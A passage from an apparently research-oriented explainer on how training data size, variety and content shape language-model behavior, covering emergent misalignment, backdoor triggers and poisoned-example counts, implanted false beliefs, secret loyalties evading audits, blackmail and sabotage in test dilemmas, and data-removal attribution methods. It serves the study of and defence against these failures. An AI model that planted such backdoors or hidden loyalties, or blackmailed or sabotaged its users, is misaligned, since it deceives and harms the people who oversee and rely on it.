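| 200 | 16 | 16 | 10% | 65% |
| 3,200 | 1 | 16 | 70% | 65% |

If she ran only the first and last rows, she would see a large rise under either explanation. Ordinary data collection makes the same comparison, since a larger set of chats usually covers more topics. The two middle rows distinguish the two explanations. If both stay low and only the last row is high, the habit needs both many chats and many topics.

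The test topic must be absent from every training set, or the 16-topic runs may do better simply because they cover the test questions. The engineer should also repeat the one-topic runs with different topics, in case cakes are unusually effective, and draw several random sets of 200, because examples that look alike can have very different effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples either lowered or raised misalignment, depending on which fifth was removed.

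Varied data might also just teach the habit more thoroughly, without helping it spread. To check, she can measure the habit on the training topics as well. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trained persona inside and outside the training domain. Across five models and various training settings, the points for each pair of domains fell near one line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

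probit(rate outside) = a + b · probit(rate inside)

With a = −1 and b = 1, for example, a rate of 50 percent inside the domain corresponds to 16 percent outside, and 84 percent inside corresponds to 50 percent outside. Suppose the one-topic runs follow this line. If a 16-topic run has rates of 84 percent inside and 50 percent outside, it falls on the same line, and the model has only learned the habit more strongly. If the rates are 84 percent inside and 75 percent outside, the habit has spread further than its strength predicts. Engineers have to fit the line to their own runs, because its slope depends on the domain and on which layers the training changes.

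### Repeating documents or writing new ones

Betley and colleagues ran this kind of test on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned on fewer unique examples of insecure code while holding the number of training steps fixed, and the resulting models were less misaligned, so repeating examples didn't fully substitute for adding new ones. But a smaller random sample of code also contains fewer kinds of vulnerability, so the result doesn't show whether the model needed more examples or more kinds of vulnerability.

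Research on false beliefs separates the two better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their standard recipe used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

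They first kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. This barely affected answers to direct questions about the claim, such as "How hot should the oven be?" But with more varied documents, models were much more likely to use the claim in reasoning when nobody had mentioned it. For instance, they might rely on the wrong oven temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. An experimenter who asked only direct questions would have missed this effect.

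The least varied corpus in this comparison consisted of paraphrases of one background text, so it differed from the others in document type as well as variety. Document type had some effect of its own. In another comparison with matched token counts, the synthetic documents worked better than plain explanatory text about the same claim.

Slocum and colleagues also trained on fewer unique documents, repeated more often, with the number of training steps fixed. They could cut the number of unique documents substantially without weakening belief in the more plausible claims, but belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge did weaken. Belief in one such claim fell from 80 to 50 percent when they used 2,000 documents repeated 20 times instead of 40,000 documents shown once.

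This changes how to interpret their sweep of document counts, which covered 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. Their token counts imply one pass through each set, so training on fewer documents also meant fewer training steps. For plausible claims, some of the apparent need for thousands of documents is probably a need for more training steps.

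Low variety can also teach the model something unintended. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and found that training had shifted their activations toward the subject of the training data, even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. This probably happened because every training example shared one concept, so a constant shift toward that concept helped on all of them. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the shift, though it sometimes also made the model learn the intended behavior less well. A chatbot trained on 3,200 pushy chats about cakes may bring up cakes whatever the topic, and a careless judge could count that as pushiness.

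### New rules instead of more practice

Variety had its sharpest effect in an artificial task. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to apply replacement rules to strings of letters. Given the rule "iss becomes art", for example, the model should turn "mississippi" into "martissippi". Every training set had one million examples, and only the number of different rules varied. The test used rules the model had never seen.

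Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they saw each training rule more than 3,000 times. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules did learn to, even when they saw each rule only a few times. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the experiment, places the jump from failure to success at around 400 rules.

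The number of rules can still overstate variety. When Zhang, Wang and Charton made some rules much more common than others, models trained on 1,000 rules began to fail because the rarest rules had almost vanished from the data, while models trained on 10,000 or more still did well. Variety within a narrow family of rules also had limited benefit. Models trained on 500 or fewer rules, all involving highly regular patterns such as strings that repeat every letter several times, didn't generalize to less regular patterns. Training on a mix of several such families worked better.

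More variety doesn't always help when the number of examples is fixed, either. Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, to apply algebra rules, then tested it on harder versions of one set of rules. They replaced some of the training examples for those rules with examples of other rules. As they replaced more, accuracy rose at first and then fell, because too few examples of the tested rules remained.

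Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a more gradual effect in a pretrained language model. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as true, using synthetic documents about many different false claims. They then asked simple questions about claims it had never trained on, and measured how often it acted on the claim without citing the prompt. The rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 claims, and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

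The first 100 claims produced most of the gain, with no sign of a threshold at several hundred. One plausible reason is that Qwen3-8B could already understand and use a claim in its prompt, whereas the small GPT-2 models had to learn string replacement from scratch. The experiment doesn't isolate variety, though. Sutradhar and Roger kept roughly 200 to 500 documents per claim, and if they did this throughout the sweep, a hundred times as many claims also meant about a hundred times as many documents.

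### Does varied training make values generalize?

AI companies can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation, so they need it to carry over from the situations in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing or sabotaging people in fictional dilemmas that gave them an incentive to do so.

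One of their tests comes close to a controlled comparison of variety. They ran reinforcement learning on harmful user requests, then added versions that kept the user's request the same but had more varied surrounding instructions, including descriptions of software tools that were never useful for the task. Misconduct in the dilemmas fell faster with the varied versions, by a small but statistically significant amount. Because the requests hadn't changed, new requests can't explain the improvement.

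A much larger difference in the same work is harder to attribute to variety. Training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test reduced misconduct to about 1 percent, and so did training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical problem. But the advice had been carefully revised, and without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

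The content of the answers also made a large difference for the dilemmas that resembled the test. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model resisting temptation lowered misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent, while answers that explained the ethical reasons for resisting lowered it to about 3 percent. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set. The number of examples and the type of situation were the same, so the improvement must have come from the content of the answers.

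Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a few examples of a different kind can greatly change a model's behavior. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a fictional charter, then on 8,192 sample decisions. In every sample, the charter and the desire for profit favored the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the samples (2 percent) with decisions that put profit above the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

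The total number of examples was the same both times. The other 8,028 samples fitted either motive equally well, so they did little to train the model toward one over the other. A plot of behavior against the total number of decisions would not have shown the effect of the few that distinguished the two motives.

In another experiment, the sample decisions demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five whether or not it was also trained on documents about the charter. Training on the documents raised its compliance with the other two rules from 19 to 53 percent, and raised a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's compliance from 26 to 37 percent. When Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with descriptions of the same total length, both models gained less. Even at a fixed number of tokens, describing a rule was less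 effective than also showing someone follow it.

More varied safety data doesn't reliably help monitors, the models that detect misconduct, either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added new kinds of bad behavior to monitors' training data. Detection of scheming consistently improved, but detection of other unfamiliar kinds of bad behavior barely changed or got worse, even though the monitors also had more training data.

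### Triggers with more conditions

Complexity can raise the number of examples needed even when the examples are varied enough. Kaneko tested this with two triggers that depend on a list of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. The simple trigger is present if the number in one secret position is at least 512. The complex trigger is present if a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-7B told triggers from non-triggers on new lists, where guessing would give 50 percent.

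| Poisoned examples with the trigger | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 51% | 58% | 79% | 91% |
| Complex trigger | 50% | 51% | 49% | 51% |

With 10,000 examples of the complex trigger, the model was 85 percent accurate on the lists it had trained on and no better than chance on new ones. It had memorized the examples without learning the rule. Three other models showed the same pattern. Someone who tested only on training examples would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor worked.

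The complex trigger is an extreme case, chosen to be practically impossible to learn this way. Kaneko's second experiment raised complexity in steps. The backdoor was meant to fire only if a prompt contained all of k different strings, with k ranging from 1 to 10. Training sets ranged from 30 to 10,000 examples, with five seeds each. The smallest set that brought the error on new prompts down to 5 percent grew with k. Neighboring set sizes differed by a factor of about three, so the experiment shows the trend more reliably than its exact shape.

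This is probably partly because a trigger with more conditions needs more varied counterexamples. To learn that all k strings are required, the model has to see training examples where just one string is missing and the answer is normal. With three strings, there are 7 incomplete combinations (counting the one with no strings), and 3 of those lack exactly one. With ten strings, there are 1,023 incomplete combinations and only 10 lack exactly one, so about 1 in 100 randomly chosen combinations would make the most useful kind of counterexample. The model could then do well in training with a looser rule, such as firing when most of the strings are present. A fair comparison across values of k should therefore control the mix of counterexamples as well as their number.

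Models also recognized some types of trigger more accurately than others when the number of examples was the same. With 10,000 triggered examples, accuracy was 90 percent for a particular statistical pattern of words, 86 percent for a sentence structure and 79 percent for a writing style.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a fixed-trigger backdoor that worked every time after 896 samples. They used 60,237 conversations to train a loyalty that appears only under certain conditions, but they didn't vary that number, so it is not a measured threshold.

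### Small datasets that produce a persona

These results might suggest that a simple backdoor takes few examples and a broad disposition takes many varied ones. But *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, contains two counterexamples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each detail is harmless and none identifies Hitler by itself, yet the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. In the other, they used 208 outdated bird names, and the model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. (Clean data can strengthen this second effect, as *Homeopathic Learning* showed.)

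The two datasets also differ in variety, since the 90 details cover many parts of a person's life and the bird names all answer one kind of question. So a small dataset can produce a disposition whether its examples are varied or narrow. In both datasets, one familiar explanation accounts for all the examples.

A simplified calculation shows why this might be enough. Imagine that the base model can speak as many different characters, and that training shifts its weight toward whichever character best predicts the data. If each example is R times as likely under the new character as under the normal assistant, then after n independent examples

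odds of the new character = starting odds × R^n

If the starting odds are one in a million, they become even after 20 examples when R is 2, and after 145 when R is 1.1. To reach even odds in 90 examples, each example has to fit the new character about 1.17 times as well as it fits the assistant, so details that reveal almost nothing alone can together make the new character as likely as the assistant. Examples with R = 1 don't change the odds, however many there are, and this is roughly the situation of the 8,028 ambiguous shipping decisions. If the character isn't available, the starting odds are zero and no number of examples can select it.

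Real training doesn't follow this formula. In the formula, an exact copy of an example adds no evidence, but in practice repeating examples strengthens what a model learns. Batch size and learning rate also affect how many examples are needed. The formula is still useful for showing why a disposition may need fewer examples than a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, because the backdoor's data have to establish a link that nothing in the model's earlier training made likely.

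### Teaching a disposition or selecting one

The 208 bird names contain no information about 19th-century technology, yet the model named the telegraph as a major recent invention. It must have learned about telegraphs before fine-tuning, so at least the content of this disposition was already there, and the new examples changed when the model would use it.

Emergent misalignment seems to work at least partly in the same way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The researchers trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One corresponds to a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. The features that mattered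 most were consistent across models trained on different subjects.

Reinforcement learning provides further support. A bad answer used for supervised fine-tuning can carry a lot of information about the character who would write it, but a reward is a single number. Rewarding reasoning models for bad answers still made them broadly misaligned, which the researchers take as a sign that the disposition is easy to specify and may already exist in the model. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to give bad advice only in the trained domain, but that general misalignment is a more stable and more efficient solution, which helps explain why training produces it.

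Another possibility is that fine-tuning wears away the model's good character more than it selects a bad one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned before fine-tuning lost the most alignment, and they interpret emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier alignment. OpenAI's experiments are evidence against erosion being the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad advice as the safety-trained version did.

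If fine-tuning only uncovered what was already in the base model, the base model's behavior should predict the fine-tuned model's behavior well. Yuchen Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 1,414 ordinary user requests. The correlation between the base model's harmlessness scores and those of the misaligned models averaged 0.30, so the base model's scores explained only about 9 percent of the variation. Internal activations before fine-tuning predicted more, 20 to 50 percent. The researchers also point out that different bad datasets produce different patterns of answers, whereas the patterns would be almost the same if the starting model determined everything.

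Another result is difficult to explain with a single dormant persona. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one Olmo model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice, then looked for the internal direction associated with misalignment in each. Removing the medical model's own direction made that model less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it made it more misaligned. Different data may select different personas, or may teach the model something else in addition to selecting a persona.

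How easily a disposition can be removed is weaker evidence. About 200 benign examples were enough to realign OpenAI's insecure-code model, which is easier to explain if the model still had the good behavior and training only had to select it. But when so few examples seem to realign a model, the result needs checking for differences in answer length, an artifact Rao and colleagues found in their own data.

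The false-belief experiments suggest that selecting a behavior the model already has and teaching it a new one are two ends of a scale. Across 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to the false answer predicted how well the belief took hold, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. Implausible claims benefited from more documents and were the ones for which repetition couldn't replace new material. The number of examples a disposition needs should likewise depend on how readily the base model already produces it.

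An experimenter could test this directly with an invented person. Ninety details about a fictional baker might teach a model her favorite music and hometown, but the model would have to make up her politics unless earlier training had described them. If the model were first trained on documents about the baker's whole life and then fine-tuned on the same details, any drop in the number of details needed would measure how much selection contributes. The nearest existing experiment is the one with the fictional charter, where the earlier documents helped the model follow rules that the examples left out, but it still complied only 53 percent of the time.

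## Removing and selecting examples: does the behavior depend on a small set?

Suppose the bakery's chatbot already steers customers toward the most expensive item, and the engineer wants to know whether a few of its 100,000 training chats caused this. To find out, she has to delete chats from the original data and train the chatbot again.

### The removal test and its reverse

The removal test has five steps:

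1. Score every training example for how much it seems to promote the behavior, and sort the examples by score.
2. Delete the top k examples.
3. Retrain from the same starting model with several seeds, and measure the behavior.
4. Do the same with k randomly chosen examples deleted.
5. Repeat for other values of k, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent of the data.

If deleting the top k examples weakens the behavior no more than deleting k random ones, the ranking is no better than picking examples at random. As a further check, deleting the bottom k should weaken the behavior less than random deletion does, or even strengthen it.

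In the reverse experiment, a selection test, the engineer trains only on the top k, the bottom k or a random k examples to see whether a small set is enough to produce the behavior. Smaller sets also mean fewer training steps, so she should repeat the test with each example shown often enough to match the number of steps in the full run.

Deleting a few examples has a small effect, which can be hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing a single example from GPT-2-small's training data. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked a different example. It removed each example from its batch without moving any later examples, so that the deletion didn't also change the order of the data. Deleting hundreds of examples at once needs far fewer runs, but using the same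 seeds and data order with and without the deleted examples still makes the comparison more precise.

### Producing the ranking

An influence function estimates how the behavior would change if one example z counted slightly more in training:

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- **φ** is a score for the behavior, such as the log-probability of a pushy reply. Its gradient, ∇φ, is the direction in which changing the weights strengthens the behavior fastest.
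- **L(z)** is the model's loss on the example. Training on z moves the weights along −∇L(z).
- **H**, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss, or how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in each direction.

A positive score predicts that giving z more weight will strengthen the behavior. H is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC, or leave it out and compare the directions of the two gradients.

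A probe takes less compute. The engineer collects pushy and neutral replies, finds the direction in the model's internal activations that best separates them, and scores each training chat by how far its activations lie in that direction. She can also subtract the activations for the reply the model would have given anyway, so that a chat scores highly only if it would teach the model something new. Third, another language model can grade every chat against a description of the behavior. It can grade only what is visible in the text, so it would probably miss a trait hidden in lists of numbers.

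*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) timed some of these methods on 1,000 examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to approximate H, while a simple probe took 57 seconds. The paper also tested the rankings by deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining. The probe often did as well as influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions. It was much less reliable when the training data were faulty math solutions and the behavior was a generally "evil" persona.

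### Why easy planting can mean hard removal

Suppose a corpus contains 6,000 interchangeable examples of a behavior, with an N50 of 100. If the behavior follows a Hill curve with a steepness of h = 2 and starts from zero, training on n of the examples produces this share of the maximum effect:

n² / (n² + 100²)

| Examples deleted | Examples left | Share of maximum effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 99.97% |
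| 1,200 (20%) | 4,800 | 99.96% |
| 5,400 (90%) | 600 | 97% |
| 5,700 (95%) | 300 | 90% |
| 5,900 (98%) | 100 | 50% |
| 5,970 (99.5%) | 30 | 8% |

Deleting a fifth of the examples has almost no effect on the behavior, and halving the effect requires deleting about 98 percent of them. To halve it, an investigator has to delete all but N50 of the examples, so the fewer examples it takes to produce the behavior, the more she has to delete. If N50 were 10, she would have to delete 5,990 of the 6,000 examples.

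Even examples that are much stronger than the rest may not be necessary. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 are each equivalent to ten ordinary examples. Together, those 60 are equivalent to 600 ordinary examples and would produce 97 percent of the maximum effect on their own. But deleting them leaves 5,940 ordinary examples, which still produce more than 99.9 percent. Deleting the 60 would halve the effect only if all the others together were equivalent to no more than 100 ordinary examples.

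### Removing and selecting bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues ran both tests on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then sampled ten answers to each of 44 general questions, had a judge rate each answer from 0 to 9, and counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. For each filtering condition they trained 12 models, one for each combination of four random initializations and three data orders.

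| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| All but a random 20% | about 45% |
| All but the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| All but the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| A random 5% only | slightly more than with all the data |
| A high-scoring 5% only | up to 60% |
| A low-scoring 5% only | about 20% |

Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95 percent of the model's answers as aligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5 percent of the data (295 examples) was therefore enough to produce the whole effect, while deleting the 1,180 most influential examples removed only about a ninth of it. This test did not find a small responsible set, if that means at most 20 percent of the data whose removal halves the behavior.

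The selection tests support a stronger conclusion than a failed deletion usually does. Even the low-scoring 5 percent produced a misalignment rate of about 20 percent. Deleting any fifth of the data would leave thousands of examples, and even a small number of weak ones can cause substantial misalignment. A much better ranking might lower the rate below 40 percent, but it's hard to see how deleting any small set would eliminate the behavior.

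The results for 1 percent of the data depend on the number of training steps. One percent is 59 examples, or four batches of 16. The training recipe raises the learning rate over the first ten steps, so a run this short never reaches the full rate, and it produced little misalignment. Paulo and colleagues then repeated each example about 100 times to match the number of steps in the full run. With this change, the most influential 1 percent recovered most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1 percent barely raised it. In the removal tests, matching the number of steps made almost no difference.

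These results could still come from a few examples that strongly promote the behavior, a few that counteract it, and a remainder that all have about the same influence. To check, the researchers sorted the data by influence, split it into ten equal groups and trained on each separately. The misalignment rate fell across the whole range, from the most influential group to the least, though not at every step. The top group's rate was 20 points above that of a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group's was 20 points below it. This suggests that influence varies gradually across the data, so the examples aren't fully interchangeable.

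The graded influence also helps explain why deleting 20 percent of the examples had any effect, which the count model above does not predict. Suppose that beyond a few hundred examples, the misalignment rate depends on the average potency of the examples rather than their number. If training on the top fifth alone would produce a rate 20 points above the average, deleting it should lower the rate by 20 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 5 points, which is about what happened. By the same reasoning, deleting the bottom fifth should raise the rate by 5 points, but it rose by almost 10, so averaging is only part of the explanation. Influence scores measure each example separately, so they don't capture how examples interact.

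It is hard to tell from the text which examples matter most. One of the ten most influential answers told a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Ratings of how wrong and how overconfident the advice was correlated only moderately with influence, and training loss and length predicted little. Part of the difference is in how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on only the least influential 20 percent of examples, it gave bad career advice a little under 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent after training on all of them.

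Identifying bad examples is also different from finding the ones that contribute most to misalignment. The researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and ranked the examples with both EK-FAC and WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. WildGuard separated good from bad advice almost perfectly, and EK-FAC made more mistakes. Yet deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than deleting those that WildGuard ranked highest.

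Selection tests are harder to interpret when a dataset mixes benign and bad examples. Kowal and colleagues trained on datasets that were half benign and half bad, and found that training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20 percent could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the score rose from roughly 1 percent to around 10 percent, according to their summary. But selecting the top examples also removes most of the benign ones, so part of the increase may come from losing data that suppressed the behavior.

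### Models disagree about which examples matter

Paulo and colleagues also scored the same bad advice with ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned, but their rankings differed. For advice about cars, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation in training explains only part of the disagreement.

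The scores only estimate each example's effect, so correlations between them don't prove that the examples themselves have different effects. The researchers therefore retrained Olmo after deleting the examples that other models ranked highest or lowest. These deletions usually shifted misalignment in the expected direction, but by less than deletions based on Olmo's own scores. The same was true when they retrained a Qwen and a Llama model. Rankings from the same model family didn't consistently work better than rankings from another family.

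An investigator who can't compute gradients for a closed model might rank its fine-tuning data using an open model instead. This would find some of the influential examples, but if removing the top-ranked examples didn't change the behavior, the result would be even harder to interpret, because the two models may depend on different examples.

### Measuring a responsible set by its size

*Datamodels*, an earlier paper on classifiers, measures this dependence by the size of a prediction's "data support", the smallest set of training examples whose removal flips the prediction. The paper estimates data support by training 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitting a linear formula for each test image. The formula predicts the classifier's confidence in the right answer from which training images were present.

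The researchers used the formula's ranking to delete 10, 20, 40 or more training images and retrain. They then estimated the number of deletions at which the average prediction would flip and added 20 percent as a margin. Retraining confirmed that deleting the resulting set was enough to flip the prediction for more than 90 percent of the 300 test images. Sets chosen by the rival methods were enough for only 60 percent. Each classifier took about 17 seconds to train, so the method was practical for small images, but 300,000 runs of even a small language model would take far too much compute.

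Yang and colleagues searched for such sets in text classifiers using influence functions instead of retraining the model many times. With simple word-count features, they found a set that worked for 78 percent of movie reviews but only 11 percent of essays. In one case, the classifier had labeled a positive movie review that mentioned sex and drugs as negative, partly because of a superficially similar negative review in the training data. Deleting that one training review was enough to change the prediction.

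Recalculating influence after a provisional deletion produced much smaller sets of examples to remove. For essays represented by features from the language model BERT, the average size fell from 484 to 135. Recalculation should matter for language models too, because a ranking computed once can miss near-duplicates. The improved method still needed checking by retraining. For tweets with BERT features, it proposed a set for 90 percent of test cases, but retraining without the set flipped the prediction in only 68 percent.

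Yang and colleagues also point out that removing any one of several different sets may flip the prediction. The smallest necessary set is therefore not always unique, and finding one doesn't show that the rest of the data are irrelevant. A follow-up, *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023), changed the labels of training examples instead of deleting them. Relabeling less than 2 percent of the data was often enough to flip a prediction, and the sets were smaller than those for deletion.

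These sizes are a poor guide to how many examples must be removed to eliminate a disposition. A classifier's prediction flips when its confidence crosses a threshold, so a small change may be enough to flip a borderline case, whereas a disposition is an average over many prompts and has no single threshold. Yang and colleagues' classifiers were also regularized logistic regressions, for which influence estimates are much more dependable than for large neural networks.

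### Factual answers and reasoning

The number of training examples responsible for a language model's behavior may depend on whether the model is recalling a fact or applying a procedure. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to estimate how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems, and the study measured influence relative to the amount of information in each answer.

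Individual documents usually had less influence on answers to math problems than on answers to factual questions. The influence of documents at the same rank also varied more between factual questions than between math problems. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others in the same way, and many of the most influential ones contained a formula or code for calculating slopes. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For math problems, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero.

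Ruis and colleagues also report evidence against the idea that facts depend on a few specific documents and reasoning on many interchangeable ones. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total positive influence on math problems than on factual questions. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, though the difference could also be noise. They scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so the most important documents for some answers may have been missing.

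These results are also scores, not removal curves, because nobody retrained the two models without the top documents. Ruis and colleagues did test removal on a smaller scale, by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension. Deleting the most influential fine-tuning documents lowered its accuracy significantly more than deleting random ones. This result supports using the method on fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show how many pretraining documents any answer depends on.

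Later work gives reason for caution about the scores themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that they knew exactly which documents taught each one. They stated each fact in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that appeared among the N highest-ranked.

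As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for another method, TRAK. For invented rules that the model had to apply to new cases, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. Keyword search did well on both tasks because each fact or rule contained distinctive words, which a broad disposition usually lacks.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the methods' averaging over all the tokens in a document, when only a few of them state the fact. The usual training loss makes this worse, because a token that the model predicts with probability p contributes a gradient proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.99, a token that states the fact counts for only a hundredth of what it would under a loss without this factor. In one test with 50 documents per fact, switching to that loss and averaging only the ten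 highest-scoring tokens raised the share for a simple gradient comparison from 0.01 to 1.00.

This weakens part of the evidence from Ruis and colleagues. A common procedure probably appears in many documents, so the low influence of each one could mean that many documents each contribute a little, or that EK-FAC becomes less accurate as the number of such documents grows. The rarity of math answers among the top documents is ambiguous for the same reason. The similar rankings for related slope problems are harder to explain as a failure of the method, since an inaccurate method would be unlikely to repeatedly rank documents about slopes near the top.

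### When a removal fails

Redundancy therefore lets the behavior survive deletion and also makes the ranking worse. If the behavior persists after a removal, we can't tell from that result alone which of these effects is responsible.

Sometimes the ranking contains useful information that deletion does not reveal. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four models learn to decline questions that nobody can answer. They used influence functions to pick 2.5 percent of the SFT data, then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers. Deletion and extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the same examples to encourage or discourage declining shifted the behavior in the intended direction, and did so more than rewriting random examples.

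Repeating the test on refusals of harmful requests showed a similar contrast. On one safety benchmark, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806. Replacing the answers in the selected examples with ones that opposed refusal lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On another benchmark, rewriting selected examples and rewriting random ones gave nearly the same scores, 0.334 and 0.346.

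Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples can be good places to intervene even when deleting them does little. But rewriting an example's answer both removes the old example and adds one that teaches the opposite. If the behavior then changes, this shows that the new examples are sufficient to change it, but not that the old ones were necessary for it.

To test whether the ranking is at fault, the engineer can run a positive control, which applies the same procedure to a behavior whose source she knows. She might add 300 chats in which the assistant discourages home delivery, then train on the combined data. She first checks that the new habit appears, and that it disappears when she retrains without the 300 chats. Then she ranks the whole dataset for that habit as if she didn't know its source, deletes the top 10 percent and retrains. In *data filtering works a lot worse than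 you would expect*, Rosser and Lee checked their ranking methods on planted bad financial advice.

| Planted habit after deleting its top-ranked chats | Pushiness after deleting its top-ranked chats | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls more than with random deletion | Falls more than with random deletion | The ranking works, and the deleted chats include a necessary set for pushiness. |
| Falls more than with random deletion | Falls no more than with random deletion | The ranking works on at least one small set. Pushiness probably has no small necessary set of a similar kind. |
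| Falls no more than with random deletion | Falls no more than with random deletion | The ranking may have failed both times, so the test can't settle whether pushiness has a small necessary set. |

The second row is convincing only to the extent that the two habits are similar. Discouraging delivery is easy to spot in a chat, so a judge or probe might find nearly all 300 examples, but pushiness may be spread over thousands of chats with only a hint of it in each. A fair control should be about as subtle and varied as the behavior being studied, and the engineer should use the same ranking method and delete the same number of examples for both.

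Whether a control succeeds also depends on how many examples were planted. Suppose a ranking finds 90 percent of them, whatever their number. With 300 planted chats, deleting the ones it finds leaves 30, which under the earlier assumptions produce 8 percent of the maximum effect. With 6,000, it leaves 600, which produce 97 percent. The first control succeeds and the second fails, even though the ranking is equally accurate in both. The engineer could therefore plant different habits with 100, 300, 1,000 and 6,000 chats and see which ones her method can remove. If it removes only the habits planted with 100 and 300 chats, its failure to remove pushiness is evidence against a responsible set of a few hundred chats, but gives little evidence about whether a set of several thousand exists.

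## Testing behaviors that nobody planted, in open post-training data

Researchers usually test attribution methods on examples they planted themselves, because then they know which ones are responsible. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed harmful or backdoored examples into ordinary instruction data and used their method to rank the whole set. On average, at least 98 percent of the 50 top-ranked examples were planted ones.

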